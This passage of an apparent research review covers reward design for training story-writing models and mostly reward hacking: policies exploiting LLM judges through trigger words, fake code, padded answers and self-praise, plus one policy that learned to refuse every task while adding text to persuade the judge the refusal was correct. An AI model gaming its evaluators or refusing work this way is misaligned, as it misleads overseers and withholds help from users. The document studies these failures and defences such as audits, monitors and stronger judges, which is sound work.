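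The scale also shrinks negative rewards. Taken literally, the formula gives an empty reply −(0.8 + 1.0) × 0.15 = −0.27, while a full-length story with a rubric total of −40 gets −0.37. A policy that wrote such bad stories would earn a higher reward by writing nothing. This should rarely have happened in POLARIS, because the original model averaged 35 points at the lengths used in training. It could matter if the same formula were used with a much weaker model.

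### Adding a human-written story to each group

Rajendhran and colleagues expected learning to slow as the policy's stories began to get similar scores. To prevent this, they added the original human story to each group of five. The judge scores this sixth story like the others. Because the policy didn't write it, the program feeds it to the policy word by word and records the probability the policy assigns to each word, so that the update can make the whole story more probable.

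The program calculates the average and standard deviation from the policy's five stories only. If these score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.071. Including the human story, with a score of 0.70, would raise the average to 0.45 and leave only one of the policy's stories above it.

The human story's advantage is (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.071 = 4.2, but the program multiplies it by a weight that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. At full weight, the advantage is 1.7, slightly higher than the 1.4 of the policy's best story. This lets the policy learn from writing it would not have produced itself, without the human story dominating the update.

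The human story has more influence when the policy's stories earn similar rewards, which is also when ordinary GRPO has the least information to learn from. If the five stories earn between 0.38 and 0.42 in equal steps, the human story's weighted advantage rises to 8.5, while the best of the five still has 1.4. The update then consists mostly of imitating the human story. If all five tied exactly, the published formula would give the human story an advantage of over 100,000, because only a tiny constant prevents division by zero. Ties should be rare, since stories of different lengths usually get slightly different rewards.

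A human story can also have a negative advantage if the judge scores the policy's stories higher, and the update would then push the policy away from the human story. Any judge bias against an unusual human style therefore affects this part of training too.

To measure what the human stories added, Rajendhran and colleagues trained another copy of the model with six of its own stories in each group. It averaged 49.7 on Story Quality, compared with 52.1 for the version with human stories and 18.5 for the original model, so the judge's scores alone produced most of the gain. The researchers trained each version only once, so the 2.4-point difference between the two trained versions could be due to chance, although it widened to 6.4 points on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words.

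### Replacing the integer with another kind of reward

Other researchers have trained on yes-or-no verdicts, pairwise comparisons and the output of small trained models. Suppose five stories, A to E, have true scores of 6.6, 6.8, 7.1, 7.4 and 8.1, and every judge is as accurate as its format allows. The table shows the advantages each format would produce. The yes-or-no judge accepts stories with a true score of at least 7, and the pairwise judge compares each of the other stories with story C, which gets a reward of 0.

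| Reward | A (6.6) | B (6.8) | C (7.1) | D (7.4) | E (8.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Nearest integer | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Yes or no | −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Better or worse than C | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Integer scores identify the best story here, but A and D tie. The yes-or-no judge distinguishes those two, but C and E tie. Exact values keep the most information, but only if the judge's decimals reflect real differences in quality.

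### A yes-or-no judge

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or buying a new car. A judge gave each greeting a 1 if it was good and a 0 if it was bad. They had another model write bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and revised the judge's instructions when the judge made mistakes. They also corrected the judge with labelled examples.

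They compared this judge with a reward model that gave continuous scores and was trained on about 6,300 pairs of greetings. Some versions of the policy first learned to imitate good greetings. The table shows how many of the greetings for ordinary occasions were acceptable to human evaluators.

| Training | Acceptable greetings |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| Imitation only | 86.2% |
| Yes-or-no judge | 92.4% |
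| Imitation, then yes-or-no judge | 90.2% |
| Imitation, then reward model | 91.2% |
| Reward model only | Training did not converge |

The best results for the judge and the reward model are too close to show that either is better. But the judge worked without the imitation stage, and the researchers found it simpler to set up. It also worked despite being lenient. In a test on 2,000 greetings, it accepted 97.7% of those that had been popular online and about 27% of those that had not.

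A yes-or-no reward gives less information as the policy improves. The judge passed 52.8% of the original model's greetings and 93.4% of the trained model's. If every greeting had the same chance of passing, all the greetings in a group of five would get the same reward in about 6% of groups at the start and 71% at the end. An integer scale could still distinguish a good greeting from an excellent one at that stage, if the judge used enough of the scale.

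However, the trained policy improved well past the threshold. Human evaluators marked each quality from 1 to 3, and its average for creativity rose from 1.96 to 2.65. A yes-or-no judge can encourage such gains because better greetings are more likely to pass. This may be harder with long fiction, because a greeting is only a sentence or two, whereas a single verdict on a 4,000-word story would have to combine a strong plot, weak dialogue and everything else.

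### A judge that reasons about pairs

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a judge to read two continuations of a story, write an analysis of both and choose the better one. They started with over 4,000 pairs on which professional screenwriters had given their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote explanations for these choices, and the researchers kept about 1,400 in which it agreed with the screenwriters and chose the same continuation regardless of which came first. They trained the judge on these examples, then trained it further with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

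On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. A reward model of the same size that gave only a number agreed 54.1% of the time. This is surprisingly low, since the similar model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes reached 78% on its own test. The weak result may therefore be due more to the training data than to the lack of written reasoning.

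GRPO needs a separate reward for each story. To get one from pairwise verdicts, the program picks one story in each group at random as a reference and has the judge compare the others with it. A story gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it loses. For five stories, this takes four comparisons instead of the 20 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

This saving makes the reward depend partly on which story happens to be the reference. The second-best story of five gets −1 if the best is the reference and +1 if any of the other three is. If the reference is the best or the worst story, as it is in two groups out of five on average, the other four all get the same reward. Integer scores would keep more of the order among those four unless the judge gave them all the same score.

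The judge's verdicts were also often wrong. If each is right 68.3% of the time and the errors are independent, all four verdicts in a group will be right only 22% of the time. The 500 test pairs were designed to differ in qualities such as dialogue and pacing, so the judge may be even less accurate when comparing stories from a single policy.

Even so, the training worked. The policy, a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on large amounts of fiction, wrote passages from outlines and character profiles. On 300 new prompts, human evaluators preferred its stories to those of its starting version in 72.4% of comparisons, with 10.1% ties, and to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1%, with 15.5% ties. It also beat an otherwise similar policy trained with the number-only reward model 62.7% of the time, which is a closer test of the judge's contribution. A judge can evidently be wrong about many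 pairs and still improve a policy, provided enough of its errors cancel out. Li, Lei and colleagues did not train a version with integer scores on the same data, so it is unclear whether comparisons work better than integer scores as a reward.

### A small model trained on human ratings

PrefBERT, a scoring model with 150 million parameters, is smaller and faster than all these judges. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5 for quality. They converted each rating to a number from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. PrefBERT reads an answer alongside a reference answer and predicts this number. A rating of 4 becomes 0.75, but the model can also predict 0.71 or 0.78, so exact ties are rare.

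The researchers used PrefBERT and three other rewards to train small Qwen models on explanations, instructions and other general writing, with answers averaging 185 words. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. The 3-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 3.59 to 3.98 with PrefBERT and to 3.99 with a reward model about 20 times PrefBERT's size. Its rating fell to 3.37 with ROUGE, the formula that counts matching words.

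*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the same work by Liang, Li and colleagues, reports human ratings that separated the two best rewards much more clearly. People rated the model trained with PrefBERT 3.36, the original model 3.21 and the model trained with the larger reward model 2.55. The larger reward model, which used no reference answer, tended to favour length. The model trained with it wrote 711 words on average, compared with 258 for the PrefBERT-trained model and 195 for the original. PrefBERT's gain over the original is uncertain because an average can't be lower than every rating it combines, yet the overall rating of 3.36 is below the published ratings for all three sets of prompts (3.5 to 3.6).

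PrefBERT gives finer scores and takes little compute, which would be useful for stories, but it needs a reference answer for comparison. Because it was trained on general answers, it may mark a good story down for differing from the reference. Retraining it for fiction would require thousands of rated stories. Rajendhran and colleagues also warn that trained reward models can become unreliable when the policy begins to write in ways the training examples didn't cover. An integer judge with a written rubric needs no such examples, and researchers can revise its instructions when they notice a new fault.

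## When training exploits the judge's errors

Researchers can correct only the faults they have noticed in a judge, and a policy may learn to exploit others during training. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. It can happen because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

Suppose a rubric gives a detective story credit if the detective explains how she identified the murderer. One policy writes "Then she explained everything", and the judge mistakenly gives full credit, although the story contains no explanation. Another policy writes a six-page explanation that ruins the suspense. The judge is right to give this story credit, because the rubric has no criterion for tedium. A better judge would deny credit to the first story but still give it to the second.

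*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger judges to detect misapplied criteria by having them apply the training judge's rubric to the same texts. If the training judge marks a criterion as met and the stronger judges all mark it as unmet, the training judge has probably made a mistake. This comparison can't reveal criteria missing from the rubric, because all the judges use the same one.

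### Why training finds rare errors

Suppose a judge gives three extra marks to any story whose last line praises the story itself, and a policy writes such a line once in 200 stories. A test on 100 stories has a 61% chance of containing no such line, and one occurrence would raise the average by only 0.03 marks. But POLARIS produced 6,400 stories during training, so about 32 would have the line even if its frequency never rose. If the other four stories in a group tie at a lower score, the story with the line gets an advantage of +2. The update then makes the line more likely, so it appears more often in later groups.

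Random errors don't build up like this, because the policy can't learn to cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by planting errors in a program that checks answers to arithmetic problems. When the program accepted or rejected some answers at random, the policy learned more slowly than it did without the errors but ended up about as accurate. When the program accepted any answer containing a certain word, the result depended on which word it was.

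With "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its correct reasoning and added the word at the start. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so there was little left to learn from and progress stalled. With "python", the policy began writing fake code with made-up results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an error-free checker.

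A checker's error rate before training didn't predict how much damage it would do. One checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it made fewer mistakes at the start. It led to worse results because it pushed the policy consistently to one side. Unfair rejections were less harmful. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. Similarly, a judge that unfairly marks down stories in the present tense might only teach the policy to use the past tense, making its stories somewhat less varied.

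A policy can exploit a judge's error only if it sometimes writes the kind of text that triggers the error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which error a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often it wrote each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted that kind. Each training step had 256 answers. If 4% of them follow one pattern and the judge accepts a quarter of those, the pattern is rewarded about 2.6 times per step. If another pattern appears in 0.5% of answers and the judge accepts 90% of those, it is rewarded only about 1.2 times per step, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner.

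In their main experiments, which used mathematics problems, a policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern with the highest predicted number of rewards came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. The researchers had deliberately trained the policy to produce these patterns, which were extremely rare in its normal answers. When they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule in four further runs, the policy exploited another each time. Fixing a known fault may therefore only change which fault the policy exploits.

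Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the policy earned few rewards for correct answers. If the judge accepts one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. In fiction, the equivalent might be a prompt for a detective story with fair clues, which a small model can rarely write. A trick that earns a high mark there would get a large advantage because few good stories would also score well.

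Before training a story policy, researchers could apply the same method by sampling its stories, listing its habits and checking how the judge marks each one. An overrated habit that the policy already has, such as ending with a moral, would be a more urgent concern than an overrated strange text that it never writes.

### A weak and a strong training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often a policy exploited real judges. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, and their data contain no fiction. Each question had its own weighted criteria. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of whole-number marks, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge credited.

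They compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three held-out judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but never supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the exploitation rate:

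exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the criterion with a weight of 3 and one of the two with a weight of 1. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
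| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate during training, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate during training, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the panel found the policy had not met. This rate counts only criteria that the judge had not credited at the previous check, so it doesn't measure the share of all credits that were wrong. The rate rose similarly for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

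The exploitation rate can also rise without new exploitation if the policy stops improving. The policy then earns fewer deserved credits, while the judge's random errors keep producing undeserved ones, so the undeserved share grows. But random errors would not keep raising the total reward. The weak judge's reward rose sharply while the panel's levelled off, which suggests that the policy was learning to trigger the judge's mistakes.

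Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical test, support this. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but later training undid part of the gain, and the score fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316.

The two training judges differed much less in an ordinary evaluation of their agreement with medical experts than in how much the policy exploited them. On a scale of 0 to 100 that weights passes and fails equally, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. The panel judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, hardly better than the strong training judge, so some of the credits that the panel rejected from that judge may have been correct.

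A stronger judge is the best-supported remedy here, although the researchers trained each version only once. It also costs more to run, and it has to judge every rollout in training. Egashira and colleagues tested a cheaper option, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on some steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly prevented the stall, but preventing the collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger, but it learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Fiction has no perfect checker, so the equivalent would be to use an expensive judge on some steps, and that judge would still make errors of its own.

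### Three kinds of judge mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain 53,447 of the cases where credit was wrongly given, and sorted the explanations into three main groups. The shares in the table come from their medical and scientific data, but the story examples are invented.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Story criterion | What the story contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The heir destroys the will and later regrets it | He burns the will and never thinks about it again |
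| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The story reveals why two sisters stopped speaking | They eat dinner in silence, and the judge assumes an old quarrel |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The keeper's fear of water changes her decision | She looks uneasily at the sea, then decides for another reason |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. The policy was apparently making greater use of weaknesses that both judges already had.

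Some features of a story rubric might help. Story Quality requires quotations, which should make it harder for a judge to credit a reason the story never gives. Whole-number marks allow partial credit for the story in which the heir burns the will without regret. But they make errors harder to define, since a judge's 7 and the panel's 6 may be a reasonable difference of opinion. An exploitation rate for stories would need a rule for how far a score must exceed the panel's before it counts as wrong.

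### When to stop, and how to slow the decline

If a policy improves for 200 steps and then gets worse, researchers could simply keep the version from step 200. The training judge's scores won't identify it, because they continue to rise. A panel can, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no other judge. They call it the self-internalisation gap, and it measures how far the policy already writes as it would if it could see the rubric. They calculated it in three steps:

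1. Show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers, first with the rubric in its prompt and then without it.
3. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it.

Suppose the typical probability of a token is 0.40 with the rubric and 0.30 without it. The gap is ln(0.30) − ln(0.40), or about −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.36 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to about −0.11, and the policy writes more like a model that has been given the rubric.

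In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the gap then levelled off or widened again. The training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so they gave no reason to stop training earlier.

The signal may work less well for stories. Before training, showing the medical policy the criteria raised the panel's score for its answers from about 0.25 to 0.75. Those criteria listed facts that a good answer should include. A general rubric that calls for vivid characters gives a writer much less help, so a small model might write nearly the same story with or without it. Researchers could check this before training by having the policy write stories both ways and comparing the scores.

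In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), a second team that included Scale AI researchers, tried to make the judge's errors harder to exploit. They again used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. On hard medical questions, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token, so they used it only for periodic checks.

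One remedy is to remove a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion isn't rewarded every time. GRPO compares the answers within a group, so they are all scored on the same criteria. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points when about half the criteria were removed at each step. On medical questions, the average score late in training was 28.2% with the full rubric and 30.1% when criteria were removed at the same rate.

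Dropout therefore slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Dropout would be easy to try with Story Quality by leaving out some of its sixteen dimensions at each step. But a trick that raises the scores on every dimension, such as one that triggers a halo effect, would still work whichever dimensions remained.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. Their judges gave integer scores from 0 to 9, which is closer to story scoring, although most tasks were general requests.

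The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, the strong judge in the Scale AI study, as the evaluating judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its marks. Some of the small judges gave a mark immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The small judges then supplied the reward for training policies, and gpt-oss-120b evaluated those policies. The table compares each small judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect) with what happened when policies trained on its rewards.

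| Training judge | Agreement | The evaluating judge's marks for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the evaluating judge's examples | 86.0 | Showed a similar hacking pattern |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the evaluating judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
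| 8B, reasoning learned from the evaluating judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Policies trained on judges without reasoning eventually earned close to the maximum reward, but the evaluating judge's scores showed that this was reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. Policies exploited even the 14B judge with rubrics, which had the highest agreement in the table, so agreement on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit a judge during training.

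The policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to have avoided the problem. One of them, which started as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, improved slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. The researchers inspected 100 of its outputs and found that in all of them it refused the task and added text meant to persuade the judge that refusing was correct.

The policy also did well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It scored 89.6%, against 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The trick therefore still worked with a different judge and with pairwise comparison as the scoring method. Two other policies trained the same way scored lower on this benchmark.

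The evaluating judge was not a very independent check, because the training judge had learned from its reasoning and probably picked up some of its weaknesses. GPT-4.1 is a separate model, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. Judges from other companies might have rejected the refusals, and a person would have needed to read only a few to notice the problem. Anyone who trains on a judge's scores should read some of the outputs, especially after a sudden rise in reward.

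These results also qualify the evidence for strong judges. GPT-OSS-120B performed well in the Scale AI study, where it checked specific criteria, but here it gave high overall marks to refusals. Specific criteria may have made it harder to score well by refusing, because a refusal doesn't contain the facts that a medical criterion requires. The training methods also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

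Liu and colleagues added instructions against the trick to the evaluating judge's prompt, but the judge still failed to detect it. Policies trained on judges without reasoning also kept hacking the reward when they were penalised for drifting from their original behaviour. The same penalty did help in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where a policy solved school mathematics problems and a small judge marked its answers from 1 to 5. Without the penalty, the judge's marks rose sharply while accuracy on new problems peaked early. The paper's own method, which discourages training from reaching points where small changes to the model change the reward sharply, gave better final accuracy. It also let a weaker judge match the results of a stronger one. The penalty's different results in the two studies may be due to the tasks,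 the judges or the length of training.

### Panels from several families

Using judges from several companies should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families. They had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

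number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of items, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

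These were classification tasks with fixed answers, and the correlation may differ for stories. Kohli also didn't test panels as rewards, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested ways to combine correlated judges during training.

How a panel combines its marks would matter in training. Suppose three judges each give five stories a 7, except that one judge gives a 10 to a story with a trick ending. Averaging the marks gives that story an 8 and the others a 7. GRPO rescales scores within the group, so the story with the trick ending still gets an advantage of +2, the same as if the faulty judge had scored alone. Using the panel's lowest mark would give every story a 7 and remove the incentive. But it would also make the reward depend heavily on the strictest judge, so an unusual story that one judge dislikes would lose its reward.

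Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only to check the results, which takes less compute than using it to score every rollout. Keeping the panel out of the reward also gives the policy less opportunity to learn the judges' weaknesses, but the policy trained by Liu and colleagues shows that this protection is incomplete.

### Planting a bias and timing its discovery

Researchers rarely know which of an ordinary judge's biases a policy has exploited or when it started. To solve this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test bed called CHERRL, described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scores the answer with a rubric, and another adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer has a chosen feature. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately.

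They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, and planted one of four biases in each run. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the total reward had clearly diverged from the original score and the feature favored by the bias had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Task | The judge's planted preference | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
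|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Health | A particular format | Not observed | |
| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A particular format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | Not observed | |

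The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. On each task, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower ratios, perhaps because ordinary training was discouraging them. This pattern comes from only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. They suggest that the policy left two biases unexploited because it rarely produced the corresponding features.

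This suggests that a policy trained to write stories will first exploit features that good stories often have anyway. If a judge overrates sensory detail, the policy will learn to add it, partly because some of it improves the stories. The excess will be harder to spot than self-praise because the early examples look like good writing.

Exploitation made the policy worse at the task. The self-praising health model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the planted bias and 42.8 before any training. A general benchmark with a model judge could fail to show this kind of damage. On Arena-Hard, the model that learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, while the version trained without the bias scored 8.5.

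### Auditing a training run

Wang and colleagues also built an auditing agent, a language model that searches the training records for signs of reward hacking. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but has no information about the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what trick the policy might have learned, measures how often the trick appears and narrows down when it began.

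The agent detected the hacking in all six runs where it occurred. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run in which it was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six runs. Comparing different stages of training is useful because a trick can look harmless in one answer and become obvious only when it starts to appear everywhere.

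All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have many, and a policy could exploit several at once. A story policy that starts to use more dialogue may be exploiting a weakness in the judge, or its stories may have improved. After an audit identifies the change, researchers still need people to compare stories from before and after it.

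An audit can also run during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a second judge reads each rollout and gives it a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for signs of hacking. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for every judge and task because the judges used different parts of the scale. Setting a threshold for fiction would require examples of both honest and hacked stories.

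## When training satisfies the rubric and not the reader

Replacing a weak judge with a strong one can fix errors in how the rubric's criteria are applied, but it doesn't add criteria the rubric lacks, such as one for tedium in the detective story.

### The same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model they had trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by comparing its answers to 500 questions with those of the original Qwen model. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged each pair of answers both with and without the question's rubric. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

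The table shows the average ratings that the judges gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

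During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics probably encouraged this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%.

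A policy can satisfy the first kind of criterion by adding sentences, which may be wrong or irrelevant. Longer answers to the same question tended to satisfy more of these criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had almost no relationship with the second kind. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by training a model on rebalanced rubrics.

Suppose the rubric for a story about a lighthouse keeper gives credit for a storm, a rescue, the keeper's fear of water and a description of the lamp room. A policy can earn all four credits by adding a paragraph for each, even if each one slows the story down.

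The judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Part of the reversal may therefore come from replacing one set of criteria with another. No doctors or patients compared the answers. The effect was also smaller on questions from HealthBench, the outside medical test, where the judges without a rubric preferred the original model in about 57% of the cases where both methods produced a winner.

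Even so, the strong training judge did not prevent the decline. In a separate comparison of all four main runs, overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong judge, and by 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak one.

### What POLARIS learned to overdo

Story Quality, the rubric behind POLARIS, is much better balanced than the medical rubrics. Penalties make up 151 of the 251 points (60%) on its sixteen dimensions. But Rajendhran and colleagues had to add one of those penalties, for overwrought language, after training on the positive dimensions produced purple prose (ornate writing that strains for effect).

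The positive dimensions may explain why this happened. They reward a distinctive voice and concrete scenes, and the highest band for scenes calls for detail that appeals to several senses. Ornate writing can look like a distinctive voice or a vivid scene.

The penalty covers forced metaphors and sentences that sound literary but mean nothing, such as "his thoughts moved like the silence of forgotten umbrellas". It also applies when each metaphor works but there are too many. The rubric's suggested test for this is whether the comparisons make the judge want to skim.

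Ornate language was the final model's most persistent fault on EQ-Bench Longform. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores for the six faults on that benchmark, where 20 is the worst score.

| Fault | Original model | Trained model | Stories by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurish | 11.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Telling instead of showing | 13.9 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative | 8.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
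| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 | 8.4 |
| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |

Scores for forced metaphors and purple prose improved less than those for any of the benchmark's other ten dimensions. The researchers suggest that the ornate style comes from tendencies in the original model that a short training run doesn't easily change. On the training rubric, prompt fulfilment and mechanical errors changed least.

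The penalty may also have been too weak to offset the rewards. Suppose extra imagery earns a story 2 more points for voice and 3 more for its scenes, but loses it 4 for overwrought language. The total still rises by 1, so training still favours the extra imagery. But the fault might have grown more without the penalty. The researchers published no matching run without it, so its effect is unknown.

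The other side effect was inflated scores for very short stories, which the length scale in the reward formula was meant to offset. At the lengths used in training, the final model wrote 99% of the words requested. When the prompt asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, it wrote 72%, compared with 88% for the original model. It had never trained on requests that long, which may explain the shortfall.

The shortfall makes the scores for long stories harder to interpret, because the evaluating judge wasn't given the requested length. The researchers also calculated an adjusted score, which converts Story Quality to a scale of 0 to 100 and multiplies it by the share of the requested length that the model wrote. Applied roughly to the published averages, this adjustment cuts the trained model's lead on the longest requests from 21 points to about 6. The adjustment is harsh, since a reader may well prefer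 a tight story of 7,000 words to a loose one of 10,000.

### Whether the gains were real

Story Quality rose from 18.5 to 52.1, which is encouraging because the judge, GPT-5.4, supplied none of the training reward. Scores also rose on four benchmarks with other rubrics.

| Benchmark | Judge | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench Longform, out of 100 | GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 59.8 |
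| EQ-Bench Creative, out of 100 | GPT-5.4 | 59.2 | 70.3 |
| LongBench-Write, out of 100 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1 | 81.2 |
| WritingBench (literature and arts), out of 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Training therefore taught the model more than how to score well with Gemini 3 Flash, its training judge. But the other judges may share some of Gemini's preferences, and Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that EQ-Bench Longform overlaps with their own rubric. The gains on WritingBench were also uneven. The average score for plot development rose from 6.4 to 8.6, while prose fell from 8.2 to 8.0 and poetry from 7.5 to 7.0. With about five prompts per category, the small declines could easily be due to chance.

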